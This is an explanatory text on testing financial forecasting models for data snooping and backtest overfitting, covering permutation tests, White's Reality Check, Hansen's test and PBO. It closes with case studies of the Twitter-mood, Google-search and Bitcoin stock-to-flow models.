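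The agent gives each candidate a share π of a fixed error budget, and a candidate passes only if its evidence reaches 20/π. A candidate with a share of 1/40, for example, must reach 800. The shares can't total more than 1, and abandoning a candidate doesn't free its share. Any change to a rule creates a new candidate, whose evidence starts again from 1. The probability of ever passing a useless rule then stays below 5%, even if the candidates are correlated and the agent invents them along the way.

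Benhamou and colleagues tested this on 24 calendar rules, such as trading only on Mondays or at the turn of the month. They created 3,000 return histories without any predictability by randomly reversing the sign of each day's returns. Repeated ordinary tests accepted at least one useless rule in 94.5% of these histories, while Promote did so in none. In a second experiment, a simulated agent kept registering whichever random series had recently done well. Ordinary tests failed in 93% of 3,000 runs, and Promote failed in 1.8%.

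The procedure is very slow. An artificial edge worth 14.4% a year before costs passed in 70% of simulations and typically took about nine years to pass. An edge of 9.6% a year passed in only 8% of simulations within the 11 years available. On real returns from January 2015 to May 2026, none of the 24 rules passed, and the highest evidence value was 1.93, far below the 480 needed. Passing shows only that a rule had an edge at some point after it was registered, and that edge may since have disappeared.

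The analyst can apply the same idea to the 52 later weeks by setting Y to 1 for a correct direction and −1 for a wrong one. With a bet of 0.1, the evidence is 1.1²⁹ × 0.9²³, or 1.4, and no other fixed bet would raise it noticeably. If the model's true hit rate is 55%, the evidence will typically take about 11.5 years to reach 20. If the analyst had instead registered all 40 versions and divided the budget equally among them, the evidence for the same model would have to reach 800, which would typically take about 26 years.

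## Repeat the whole search on resampled and artificial data

Formulas that correct for a search need the number of trials and a measure of how similar the trials were, and both are hard to estimate. An analyst who still has the code can avoid estimating them by running the same search on data with no real pattern and seeing how good the best result usually is.

### Shuffle the returns and search again

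A permutation test does this with the analyst's own data:

1. Put the 104 weekly returns in random order and leave the predictors where they are. Each week's predictors now sit beside a return from some other week, so any relation between them is accidental.
2. Repeat every modelling choice on the shuffled data. For the analyst, that means fitting all 40 versions and keeping the one with the highest R².
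3. Record that R².
4. Do this 999 times.
5. Count the shuffles whose best R² was at least 0.15, add one for the original order, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

If 359 shuffles reach 0.15, the p-value is 360/1,000, or 0.36. The formula gave the same figure for ten independent trials, but with shuffling the analyst doesn't have to guess the number of independent trials, because the versions use the same predictors in the shuffled data as in the original and so resemble each other about as much.

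The second step matters most. An analyst who shuffles the returns but refits only the winning version will get a p-value of about 0.044 again, because this repeats the fitting but not the search. A computer can't rerun decisions the analyst made by looking at charts, so the cautious solution is to rerun every version the analyst might have chosen.

If a predictor contains the index's own price or past returns, the analyst should recalculate it from the shuffled returns. This keeps Stambaugh's bias in the shuffled results and helps to expose leaks, such as the 13-week centred average that could explain the analyst's R² by itself. When the average is recalculated after each shuffle, the shuffled data contain the same leak, so the original R² looks ordinary by comparison. It would look impressive if the analyst shuffled the finished table instead, because that destroys the leak.

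### What shuffling destroys

The test assumes that every order of the returns was equally likely, which isn't true if returns are autocorrelated. Shuffling single weeks then overstates the number of independent observations, and the p-value comes out too low. The analyst could reduce the problem by cutting the 104 weeks into 26 blocks of four and shuffling the blocks, which keeps the order within each block. Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence but leave fewer ways to rearrange the data. For overlapping 13-week returns, it is better to shuffle the weekly returns and then rebuild the 13-week returns from them, so that every shuffled sample has the same overlap as the original.

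If a predictor such as trading volume takes its extreme values in turbulent weeks, reordering the returns, even in blocks, separates the turbulent returns from those values. An alternative is to leave each return in its week and randomly reverse the sign of its deviation from the average. This keeps the large moves beside the extreme predictor values but makes their direction random. It works only if rises and falls of the same size are about equally likely.

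There is some evidence that these methods work. LeCompte's *Methods for Mitigating Data Snooping Bias* describes a 2018 study in which Perumal and Flint compared several corrections on simulated data with artificial trading rules. Permutation and White's Reality Check reduced the bias most, and every method tested did much better than a simple t-test.

### White's Reality Check

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, resamples the forecasting results instead of refitting the models. The test needs each version's forecasts for weeks not used to fit it, along with forecasts from a benchmark. Its null hypothesis is that even the best version is no better than the benchmark.

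1. For each version and week, subtract the version's squared error from the benchmark's. (For a trading rule, subtract the benchmark's return from the rule's.)
2. Average these differences over the n weeks and multiply by √n. Call the largest result V.
3. Draw a new sample of n weeks. Start at a random week. After each one, jump to another random week with probability q, and otherwise take the next week in the calendar. The blocks then have an average length of 1/q weeks. Use the same weeks for every version, which preserves the correlations between versions.
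4. For each version, subtract its original average difference from its average in the new sample and multiply by √n. Record the largest result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of the recorded results that exceed V.

The subtraction in step 4 gives every version a true advantage of zero, so the recorded results show how good the best version would look through luck alone.

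White tried this on daily S&P 500 returns with 29 technical indicators, such as recent price changes and moving averages. He fitted a regression on every set of three indicators (3,654 sets) and compared the forecasts over 758 days from 1991 to 1994. The best model predicted the direction correctly on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for a benchmark that used only the average past return. Its p-value was 0.0036 when it was treated as the only model, but 0.204 in the Reality Check.

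A Bonferroni correction would multiply the p-value of 0.0036 by 3,654 and cap the result at 1. The Reality Check raises the p-value only to 0.204 because many of the regressions share two of their three indicators and make similar forecasts. The formula for independent trials would give the same increase for only about 60 models.

The method also lets different people add to one search. A second researcher needs the data, the benchmark, the random seed, V and the largest result from each resample, but not the first researcher's models.

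Its main weakness for short samples is estimation error. White proves that the coefficients don't need refitting in every resample, but the proof applies to large samples, and for some performance measures it also requires the fitting period to be much longer than the test period. With 104 weeks for fitting and 52 for testing, the p-value is only approximate. *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions* (Corradi and Swanson, 2011) reviews versions that allow for estimation error.

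### Hansen's test of superior predictive ability

The Reality Check can miss a good model if the search also included bad ones. Suppose an analyst tests two versions over 52 weeks. Version A beats the benchmark by an average of 1.0 squared percentage points, and its weekly differences have a standard deviation of 4. Version B loses to the benchmark by an average of 3.0, with a standard deviation of 12. V is √52 × 1.0, or 7.2. In the resamples, the Reality Check treats B as if it were as good as the benchmark. Because B's weekly differences vary so much, its resampled statistic exceeds 7.2 about 27% of the time, compared with 3.6% for A. If the two are independent, the p-value is about 0.30, and B accounts for nearly all of it even though it lost to the benchmark.

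Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability changes two steps:

- It divides each version's average difference by its standard error, in the original data and in the resamples, so that an erratic version can't dominate just by having large swings.
- In the resamples, it sets a version's true advantage to zero only if its t-statistic is above −√(2 ln ln n), which is −1.66 for 52 weeks. A version below that level keeps its poor average.

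Version A has a t-statistic of 1.80 and version B has −1.80. B therefore keeps its poor average in the resamples and almost never reaches 1.80, so the p-value falls to about 0.036. Software for the test usually also reports a lower and an upper p-value. If they are far apart, the result depends heavily on how the test treats the bad versions.

### A century of technical trading rules

The best-known application of the Reality Check is *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (1999), in which Sullivan, Timmermann and White re-examined a study by Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron. The earlier study had found that 26 trading rules all beat holding cash when applied to the Dow Jones index from 1897 to 1986. Such rules may have become popular because they had worked in those years, so Sullivan and colleagues built a set of 7,846 rules of types that traders had used during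 the period, including moving averages and rules that buy when the price breaks out of a range.

| Data | Rule | Return per year | p-value, rule alone | Reality Check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow, 1897–1986 | Best of 7,846 | 18.7% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow, 1987–1996 | Best rule from 1897–1986 | 2.8% | 0.322 | not needed |
| Dow, 1987–1996 | Best of 7,846 in this period | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
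| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | Best of 7,846 in this period | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

The best rule up to 1986 compared the index with its five-day moving average. It easily passed the Reality Check but earned little over the next ten years. With 90 years of data, luck in searching these 7,846 rules is unlikely to explain the earlier profits. But the test can't show whether anyone could have earned those profits or whether they would last.

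Traders may not have been able to earn these returns. When Sullivan and colleagues delayed every trade by a day, the best return over the full century fell from 17.2% a year to 7.8%. Much of the profit therefore depended on trading immediately at closing prices that may have been out of date. The five-day rule also traded about 63 times a year, and costs of 0.27% per trade would have wiped out its profit.

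The last two rows, by contrast, show that a search of the later data would have found rules that looked significant on their own but were unremarkable as the best of 7,846 candidates.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) propose a test that uses no benchmark. It measures how often the version that performs best in one half of the data ranks below the median in the other half. They call this frequency the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) and the method combinatorially symmetric cross-validation.

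The analyst would take a table of weekly trading returns, with 104 rows and a column for each of the 40 versions, and cut it into eight blocks of 13 weeks. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight blocks. For each choice, the analyst would find the version with the best Sharpe ratio in those four blocks and rank it against the other 39 in the remaining four.

A smaller example has five versions and four blocks, which gives six splits. The average weekly returns, in per cent, are as follows.

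| Version | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| D | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| E | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The next table uses the average return as the score. A rank of 5 is the best, and the relative rank is the rank divided by one more than the number of versions.

| Blocks used to choose | Best version | Average there | Average in the other blocks | Rank there | Relative rank |
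|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 0.45 | −0.20 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 3 | B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 1 and 4 | A | 0.50 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 and 3 | C | 0.40 | −0.30 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 and 4 | B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 3 and 4 | B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.67 |

The relative rank is below 0.5 in three of the six splits, so the PBO is 50%. This figure applies to the procedure of picking whichever version did best on half of the data. It doesn't mean that version B, the best over all four blocks, has a 50% chance of being useless. B did well on the other half every time it was picked.

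#### How to read the result

Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if its probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is above 5%. They tried the method on 8,800 settings of the day-of-the-month trading rule. On random prices, the best setting had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27 and the PBO was 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the PBO fell to 13%, still above their 5% limit.

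PBO should average around 50% on pure noise, because the winner in one half of the data is equally likely to rank anywhere in the other. CRAN's *Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, the guide to an R package for the method, can easily give a different impression. Its example uses 100 random series and eight blocks and produces a PBO of exactly 100%. This happens because the code first shifts every series to the same overall average, so a series that does well in one half has to do badly in the other.

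The PBO compares versions only with each other, so it can also be high when all of them are good and nearly equal, or low when all of them lose money but one reliably loses less. Leakage also lowers the PBO, because a leaked predictor works in every block.

#### Limits with two years of data

The method needs the returns of every trial, including the failures. Bailey and colleagues warn that hiding trials leads to an underestimate of overfitting. Adding versions that are bound to fail also lowers the estimated probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), because it lowers the median against which the best in-sample version is judged.

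The 70 splits contain far less information than 70 separate tests because they form 35 mirror-image pairs and all reuse the same 104 weeks. If the splits were independent, a PBO of 50% would have a standard error of 6 percentage points, but the real uncertainty is considerably larger. Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks in most cases, which gives 12,870 splits. They calculate a standard error of less than half a percentage point, but that calculation also treats the splits as independent.

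Each split also leaves only 52 weeks of data for choosing a version, and over that period luck moves an annual Sharpe ratio by about 1 in either direction. The analyst's real choice was somewhat more reliable because it used 104 weeks. Bailey and colleagues say the data should cover twice as many observations as the choice uses, which for the analyst would be 208 weeks.

If the analyst fits each regression's coefficients to all 104 weeks, both halves of every split influence the forecasts, and the PBO measures only the overfitting from choosing among the 40 versions, not from fitting their coefficients. Measuring both requires refitting all 40 versions on the four chosen blocks in each split, a total of 2,800 regressions.

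### Run the workflow in markets with nothing to find

Artificial returns are an alternative to rearranging real ones. In the audit that Nikolopoulos published in April 2026, a researcher runs the complete workflow, from preparing the data to placing the trades, in five artificial markets:

- independent random returns
- returns that switch between calm and turbulent periods
- prices that bounce between the buyer's and the seller's price
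- returns driven by a common market factor, with no extra profit to find
- returns whose volatility rises after large moves and then fades

The workflow fails if its walk-forward result is too good to be chance in any of the five, with the 5% error rate divided among them. If it passes, the researcher runs it on real data and measures the gap between the best in-sample statistic and the same version's walk-forward statistic. A gap larger than the search would normally produce without predictability suggests overfitting.

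Nikolopoulos simulated ten years of independent daily returns 1,000 times for each search size to show how searching widens this gap. The t-statistics in the table are absolute values, which average 0.8 for a single useless strategy.

| Strategies tried | Best in-sample statistic | Same strategy, walk-forward | Searches with a "significant" in-sample winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5% |
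| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

A workflow that only overfits will usually pass the tests on artificial markets. A workflow that picked the best of 100 noise predictors had a significant in-sample result about 99% of the time, but a significant walk-forward result only about 6% of the time. The artificial markets are better at exposing errors that survive a walk-forward test. For example, a workflow that used the next day's return failed every time. A rule that bought after falls failed every time in the market with bouncing prices, and about 5% of the time in the other markets for which Nikolopoulos gives results.

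The simulations also show why rerunning a search can be better than estimating its effective number of trials. Tuning a boosted-tree model (one that adds up many small decision trees) over 400 settings had an effective number of trials of only 2.9. Three independent trials would give a best statistic of about 1.3 on average, but the tuning reached 2.56.

The audit has little power to detect rare patterns. Nikolopoulos planted a real effect in which part of a large daily move continued the next day. The audit detected a moderate effect 64% of the time when the effect followed moves of more than one standard deviation. The detection rate fell to 5.6% when the threshold was three standard deviations, hardly more than the 5% expected without any effect.

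#### Three real cases

Nikolopoulos writes in the abstract that the case studies confirm that many apparent findings are artefacts, but the cases themselves are more mixed. A deep-learning model of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had no detectable advantage over holding the fund after 2015 (p = 0.93). The model traded more in turbulent periods, but it did the same in artificial markets with clustered volatility, so the extra trading wasn't a sign of skill.

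By contrast, the checks changed the results little in the other two cases. The profits of a ridge regression that chose among 25 US share portfolios had a t-statistic of 3.2 over 419 months. Adjusting for the market, company size and value lowered it only to 2.7, although another factor, such as momentum, might still explain the profits. Nikolopoulos checked whether random cross-validation exaggerated the accuracy of volatility forecasts and found practically no exaggeration, with an R² of 0.212 under random cross-validation and 0.211 in a walk-forward test.

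Unlike resampled data, artificial markets depend on a model that someone has to design. Bailey and colleagues point out that this model may itself be overfit or lack important features of the real market. A researcher could also adjust a workflow until it passes tests on five known markets. To prevent this, Nikolopoulos suggests that auditors draw the markets' settings at random and keep them secret.

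### Which test to use

The choice of test depends mostly on which parts of the original search the analyst still has. If the analyst has the raw data and can rerun every step, a permutation test is the best default for a small regression, because it accounts for both the fitting and the selection. The test should start by shuffling the raw returns, or, if they are clearly not independent, by shuffling them in blocks or flipping their signs at random. Tests on artificial markets are worth adding when the workflow has many processing steps where a data leak could go unnoticed.

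If rerunning the search is impractical but every version's out-of-sample forecasts or returns still exist, Hansen's test is the better choice. It is usually preferable to the original Reality Check when the versions differ widely in quality. The PBO needs the same kind of records and is a useful supplement for judging whether picking the past winner helps at all. It shouldn't be the only test, because it has no benchmark. It also shouldn't be used to choose a model, since that would be another search.

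If only the best version's results were kept, none of these tests is possible, and the evidence has to come from later data. The analyst in the example has the code and all 40 versions, so the permutation test is the right way to check the R² of 0.15.

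## What happened to three published models

The analyst with 104 weeks of data is invented, but real models with similar weaknesses have attracted investors and wide press coverage. Three of the best known have since been tested.

| Model | Data | Headline result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter mood (2010) | Ten months of tweets and daily share prices | 13 of 15 days correct | No significant relation in a longer sample |
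| Google searches for "debt" (2013) | Seven years of weekly searches and prices | Return of 327% | Little or no gain after 2012 |
| Bitcoin stock-to-flow (2019) | 111 months of prices | R² of about 0.95 | Price at less than half the forecast by the end of 2021 |

### Twitter mood and the Dow

In October 2010, Bollen, Mao and Zeng reported in *Twitter mood predicts the stock market* that the calmness of Twitter users could predict the daily direction of the Dow Jones Industrial Average with 86.7% accuracy. (The abstract has 87.6%, with two digits swapped.) They collected 9.9 million tweets from 28 February to 19 December 2008 and kept those with phrases such as "I feel". One program scored each day's tweets as positive or negative, and a second scored six moods (calm, alert, sure, vital, kind and happy), so they had seven daily series to try.

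"Twitter mood predicts the stock market" first tested whether adding a mood series improved a regression that forecast the Dow's daily change from its own past changes. With seven series and between one and seven days of past mood, this took 49 tests. Four p-values were below 0.05, where luck alone should produce two or three. All four were for calm, with two to five days of past mood, so they amount to little more than one finding. The lowest was 0.013. The chance of getting at least one p-value that low by luck is between 9%, if the number of days made no difference and there were really only seven independent tests, and 47%, if all 49 tests were independent.

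Even the sample size is unclear. The stated period, 28 February to 3 November, has about 175 trading days, but a footnote gives the series length as 64 days. That is the number of trading days from 1 August to 30 October, a shorter period for which the paper also reports a result.

#### Fifteen days in December

The 86.7% comes from a second stage, in which a neural network used the Dow's last three closing values, with or without mood scores, to predict the next one. Bollen and colleagues trained it on data up to 28 November 2008 and tested it on the 15 trading days from 1 to 19 December. They tried eight sets of inputs.

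| Inputs added to past prices | Correct days out of 15 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Positive or negative score | 11 |
| Calm | 13 |
| Calm and alert | 9 |
| Calm and sure | 7 |
| Calm and vital | 9 |
| Calm and kind | 11 |
| Calm and happy | 12 |

The probability of guessing at least 13 of 15 days correctly by flipping a coin is (105 + 15 + 1)/2¹⁵, or 0.37%. The probability that at least one of eight independent sets of guesses does this well is 2.9%, so the number of versions in the table is not enough to dismiss the result.

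Bollen and colleagues also chose the test period. They picked these three weeks because the market had calmed down and nothing unusual was happening, which they could know only afterwards. To correct for this, they calculated a 3.4% chance that coin flips would do as well in at least one of the roughly 10.9 periods of that length in their data. But this calculation leaves out the eight versions. Allowing for both the choice of period and the number of versions gives about 28%, which is probably too high because the versions share inputs and the researchers had a reason for choosing that period.

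A better comparison is with the version that had no Twitter data, which got 11 days right. Adding Calm raised this by two days. McNemar's test, which counts only the days on which two models disagree, can't give a one-sided p-value below 0.25 for a difference of two. The seven versions with mood data averaged 10.3 correct days, fewer than the 11 without it. This check uses only numbers from the original paper.

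The version without Twitter data also did suspiciously well. Coin flips would get 11 or more of the 15 days right about 6% of the time, so the accuracy it achieved from past prices may have been luck. Fifteen days are too few to tell, because the 95% confidence interval for a hit rate of 13 out of 15 runs from about 60% to 98%.

#### The failed replication

Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, tried to reproduce the first stage. They bought the tweets from Twitter and recovered about 90% of the original data; users had deleted the rest. The program that measured calm was proprietary, so they built their own calm scores from word lists and focused on the version that looked most like the published chart.

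In the original period, that version had a p-value of 0.029 with five days of past mood, and between 0.054 and 0.084 with one to four days. Bollen and colleagues had left out all tweets from 2007 and early 2008 without explaining why. When Lachanski and Pav extended the sample back to July 2007, the lowest p-value rose to 0.126. All these p-values are too low, because each is the lowest of several obtained by treating weekends in different ways.

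They also forecast the 40 trading days from 4 November to the end of 2008. A linear model fitted to the longer sample got 25 days right with mood and 24 without. A more flexible model got 23 right with mood and 27 without. The linear model fitted only to the original period got 24 right with or without mood.

The replication shows that an ordinary measure of calm, applied to nearly the same tweets, has no dependable relation to the Dow, but it doesn't prove that the original calm series was useless. Twitter was tiny in 2007, and Lachanski and Pav required only one matching tweet a day. Scores based on so few tweets are noisy enough to hide a real effect. Lachanski and Pav also couldn't run the original program, and say they had asked its creators for help since 2012 without a meaningful response.

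Information from the future may have contributed to the original result. Bollen and colleagues described scaling each day's mood by the average and standard deviation of the days on both sides of it. The journal version says that the neural network used unscaled scores, but not which scores the 49 tests used. Lachanski and Pav worked out what such scaling would do if mood merely reacted to the market on the same day. A market rise tomorrow would lift tomorrow's mood, which would raise the average that today's mood is compared with and lower today's scaled score. With four days on each side, the scaled score could have a correlation of about −0.11 with the market's change on each of the next four days, without any forecasting ability. However, when they scaled their own series this way, it didn't predict the Dow in the original period, so the leak is still only suspected.

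A London hedge fund, Derwent Capital Markets, hired Bollen and Mao as consultants and set out to trade on Twitter mood. It closed within a year and sold its assets for about £120,000, against a guide price of £5 million. Funds close for many reasons, so this is weak evidence against their model by itself. But Pav calculated in 2012 that a true accuracy of 86.7% would give an annual Sharpe ratio above 8, more than twenty times that of the US stock market. A fund with that ratio would lose money in about one month out of a hundred. This calculation gave a strong reason to doubt the 86.7%, and anyone could have made it before investing.

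### Google searches for "debt"

Tobias Preis, Helen Susannah Moat and Eugene Stanley published *Quantifying Trading Behavior in Financial Markets Using Google Trends* in April 2013. Their trading rule compared a week's Google searches for a word with the average of the previous three weeks. It called for a bet on a fall in the Dow over the following week if searches had risen, and on a rise if they had dropped. The idea was that worried investors look for information before they sell.

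Warwick Business School's *Tobias Preis finds out if Google can predict the stock market* describes a test of 98 search terms, including "revenue", "unemployment" and "nasdaq", using data from 2004 to 2011. The best term, "debt", returned 327%, according to Zhong and Raghib's *Revisiting the use of web search data for stock market movements* (2019). The Dow rose by about 16% in those seven years.

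One can estimate how likely a useless rule is to gain 327% by luck. Suppose the Dow's weekly returns have a standard deviation of 2.5% and a rule flips a coin each week to decide whether to go long or short. Over 370 weeks, its total log return has a standard deviation of 2.5% × √370, or 0.48. A gain of 327% is a log return of 1.45, which is three standard deviations above zero. About one such rule in 800 would do this well, but the best of 98 independent ones would do so about 12% of the time.

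That 12% is only a rough guide. Searches for "stocks" and "finance" rise and fall together, so testing 98 terms is less likely to produce a good result by chance than testing 98 independent rules. But the count leaves out the three-week average, the one-week holding period and the direction of the bet, as well as hindsight in the choice of words. Anyone listing financial terms in 2011 knew that a debt crisis had dominated the previous four years, whereas someone making the same list in 2004 might not have thought of "debt".

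#### Illnesses, classic cars and arcade games

A direct way to measure the effect of searching is to repeat the search with words that shouldn't predict the market. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013) did this in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, using words for illnesses, classic cars and arcade games. They found that random finance-related words contained no more exploitable information than these words did. The test resembles searching artificial data, but it keeps the real market data and the quirks of Google's figures, which an artificial series might miss.

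Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed also found that other keywords, applied to suitable assets, gave robustly profitable strategies, and they took this as support for the general idea of forecasting from searches. Their evidence counts against the claim that a word works because it is about finance.

The original authors' best defence is that terms more closely related to finance earned higher returns in their tests, which one wouldn't expect if the whole result came from picking the luckiest of 98 words. But a single event could produce the same pattern. In the autumn of 2008, people increasingly searched for financial terms as the market fell, so a rule that sold after a rise in searches would have done well with many such words at once. The ranking of the words would then reflect one crisis rather than seven years of separate evidence.

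#### Later years

According to Preis's website, the search data for the study were downloaded in April 2011, two years before publication. By the time the paper appeared, the authors could have tested "debt" as a single rule chosen in advance on about 100 weeks of later data. That test would have been too short to confirm a small advantage, but long enough to cast doubt on a rule that was supposed to earn over 20% a year.

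Zhong and Raghib tested the "debt" rule from January 2008 to March 2017. It returned 95%, compared with 61% for holding the Dow. Random bets did better than the rule about 12% of the time. Its average weekly return was 0.17%, against 0.13% for the index, and each average has a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the difference. The test also ignored trading costs, which matter for a rule that can switch positions every week.

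This test favoured the rule because its first three years were part of the original sample. The rule made most of its gains between late 2008 and mid-2010, within those three years, and its value stopped growing after 2012. The Dow rose by about two-thirds between early 2011 and March 2017. A chart of the running total would have shown in 2013 how much of the 327% depended on the crisis.

Science News' *Web searches for money words anticipate market moves* reported Preis's warning that the signal could become useless once many people knew about it. Publicity can't explain why the good period ended in mid-2010, almost three years before publication, though it may explain why the rule earned nothing in later years. A 2014 follow-up by the same group also found that its search terms had worked only from 2006 to 2011. The relation was either specific to the crisis or never existed.

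Zhong and Raghib think the problem is keeping the same words for years. Their strategy picked new search terms every week from Google Correlate, a service that listed the searches most closely correlated with a given series. It returned 499% over the same nine years, and random bets matched it less than once in a thousand tries. That is much stronger evidence than there was for the "debt" rule. However, the 499% includes the years they used to tune the strategy, and they compared it with random bets as if it were the only strategy they had tried. They also left out trading costs. Google Correlate provides no data after March 2017, so nobody can run the same strategy on later years.

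### Bitcoin's stock-to-flow model

An anonymous analyst known as PlanB popularised the stock-to-flow model of Bitcoin's price in the spring of 2019. The stock is the number of bitcoins in existence and the flow is the number created in a year, so a high ratio of stock to flow means that new supply is scarce. Bitcoin's software halves the reward for creating new coins about every four years, which roughly doubles the ratio. The model regresses the logarithm of Bitcoin's total market value on the logarithm of this ratio. Because the future supply is known, the model can produce a price for any future date.

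*Dissecting the stock to flow model for Bitcoin* (Morillon and Chacon, 2022) reports that PlanB used monthly data from December 2009 to February 2019, which is 111 observations. The model had an R² of about 0.95. But only two halvings had occurred by then, in 2012 and 2016, and the stock-to-flow ratio rose smoothly between them. The sample therefore had only two sudden changes in scarcity to which the price could respond. As with the "net liquidity" model, both series were rising, so a high R² was to be expected even if neither influenced the other.

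After the third halving in May 2020, Bitcoin rose from about $9,000 to above $60,000 within a year, roughly as the stock-to-flow model had forecast. This out-of-sample success, which the Twitter and Google models never had, made stock-to-flow famous. But it was a single event, in a period when many speculative assets rose sharply.

The next forecasts failed. PlanB expected a price of at least $100,000 by the end of 2021, but Bitcoin ended that year at about $46,000 and 2022 below $17,000. A refit in 2023 still gave an R² of about 0.94. The failure had little effect on R² because R² measures fit over the whole history, in which the price rose from cents to tens of thousands of dollars. An error of a factor of two or three for a couple of years is small compared with that range.

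A model can have an R² of 0.94 and still fit too loosely to justify a forecast precise enough to trade on, as this one did. Bitcoin's price since 2010 has varied so widely that the unexplained 6% corresponds to a typical error of a factor of about 2.3. A forecast of $100,000 therefore meant a range of about $43,000 to $230,000, which should have contained the price only about two-thirds of the time. The 2021 result fell just inside that range.

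#### Scarcity or the calendar?

The stock-to-flow ratio rises with time, so an obvious check is whether it explains anything that the date doesn't. Baquero's survey *Bitcoin Price Prediction* (2026) reports that Shelton tested this in 2024 and found a correlation of 81% between the stock-to-flow variable and the logarithm of time. Stock-to-flow was no longer significant once Shelton's regression allowed for time effects. It explained Bitcoin's returns in-sample but had little or no ability to predict them out-of-sample.

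Shelton tested fifteen predictors of Bitcoin's returns in walk-forward tests. Baquero and Menezes report that one of them, the logarithm of time, had an in-sample R² of 0.002 and an out-of-sample R² of −0.070. When they used the same variable to fit the price level, it had an R² of 0.96, slightly higher than stock-to-flow's. A model that uses only the date can therefore match the fit that made stock-to-flow famous and still be unable to forecast returns. Shelton found that combining stock-to-flow with other signals earned positive out-of-sample returns, but that doesn't show how much stock-to-flow contributed.

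Morillon and Chacon give another reason for doubt. Traders know years in advance how many coins will be created, so they should already have taken a halving into account, and the price should not jump when it happens. The model also ignores demand, and it implies that the price will rise towards infinity as the creation of new coins approaches zero.

They are less critical of how the model was built. Its estimates barely changed when they used daily, weekly, monthly or yearly data, or smoothed the ratio differently, and they think this reduces the worry about data mining. This does suggest that PlanB didn't get the result by picking a lucky data frequency. But all these versions use the same upward trend, so their agreement isn't evidence that the relation will hold in future.

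Many charts that made the model popular showed "predicted" prices for the same years used to fit it. Morillon and Chacon avoided this by refitting the model each year on past data only. A strategy that bought Bitcoin when it was below the model's price and bet against it when it was above earned far less than holding it. Holding is a harsh standard, since almost any rule that sometimes bets against an asset will do badly if the asset rises a thousandfold. A comparison with random bets made equally often would be fairer. Still, the result gives no reason to use the model for trading.

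PlanB still publishes forecasts, and Baquero cites a range of $250,000 to $1 million for the 2024–2028 halving cycle. The top of that range is four times the bottom, so the forecast will be hard to prove wrong before 2028.

### The best-fitting Bitcoin curve and the best forecast

In their May 2026 study, Baquero and Menezes fitted curves to daily prices from August 2010 to March 2026. The sum of three S-shaped curves, each representing a wave of adoption, fitted best but forecast poorly. A power law, in which the price is proportional to the time since January 2009 raised to a power of about 5.6, fitted slightly less well.

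They then refitted each model at the start of every year from 2014 to 2024, using only earlier data, and forecast up to 24 months ahead. The table shows the models' average errors as factors, so an error of 2 means that the forecast was typically twice or half the actual price.

| Model | Coefficients | In-sample R² | Error after 1 month | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
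| Three S-curves | 10 | 0.974 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Flexible spline | 10 | 0.965 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Power law | 2 | 0.960 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Random walk with average past growth | 2 | – | 1.3 | 5.5 | 14.5 |
| No change from today's price | 0 | – | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

The S-curves did badly because each one levels off. When fitted in 2016, they described the waves that had already happened and then forecast a flat price, so they missed the next wave. The random walk's forecasts were too high because it extended Bitcoin's explosive early growth. The power law's growth slows with time, from about 180% in 2014 to 44% in 2024, which turned out to be roughly right. A fourth type of model, a polynomial with ten coefficients, had an in-sample R² of 0.966 but gave absurd forecasts, much like Leinweber's polynomial for the S&P 500.

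The in-sample ranking was misleading even as a description of the past. Baquero and Menezes generated artificial prices from a power law with slow-moving noise, and the three S-curves beat the true model on AIC by a wider margin than on real prices. The real deviations from the power law have a day-to-day correlation of 0.998, so on a standard approximation the 5,699 daily prices contain about as much information on the average deviation as six independent observations. The AIC calculation assumes all 5,699 are independent, so a flexible curve scores far too well by following the noise.

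#### What 11 starting points can support

The power law significantly beat other baselines at 12 to 24 months, but its lead over the simplest one, a forecast of no change, wasn't significant (p = 0.20 at 12 months, 0.09 at 18 and 0.08 at 24). At one and three months, the no-change forecast was significantly better.

The two-year forecasts overlap, which also limits what the study can show. Even with six separate periods, a model would have to win all six to pass a simple test that counts wins, because five wins out of six has a p-value of 0.11. The results are good enough to reject a model that is typically wrong by a factor of 15, or by a factor of more than 200, as one automatically selected time-series model was after 24 months. They aren't good enough to rank the better models precisely.

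The earliest starting points have a further weakness. Each forecast used coefficients estimated from past data, but the power law itself was suggested only after those starting points. Baquero traces the idea to a 2014 Reddit post that linked Bitcoin's price to the size of its network, and to another from September 2018 that explicitly described a power law in time. Someone choosing a curve in January 2014 would have had little reason to pick this one. Only the six forecasts from 2019 onwards test the curve entirely on data from after it was proposed, and they contain just three separate two-year periods.

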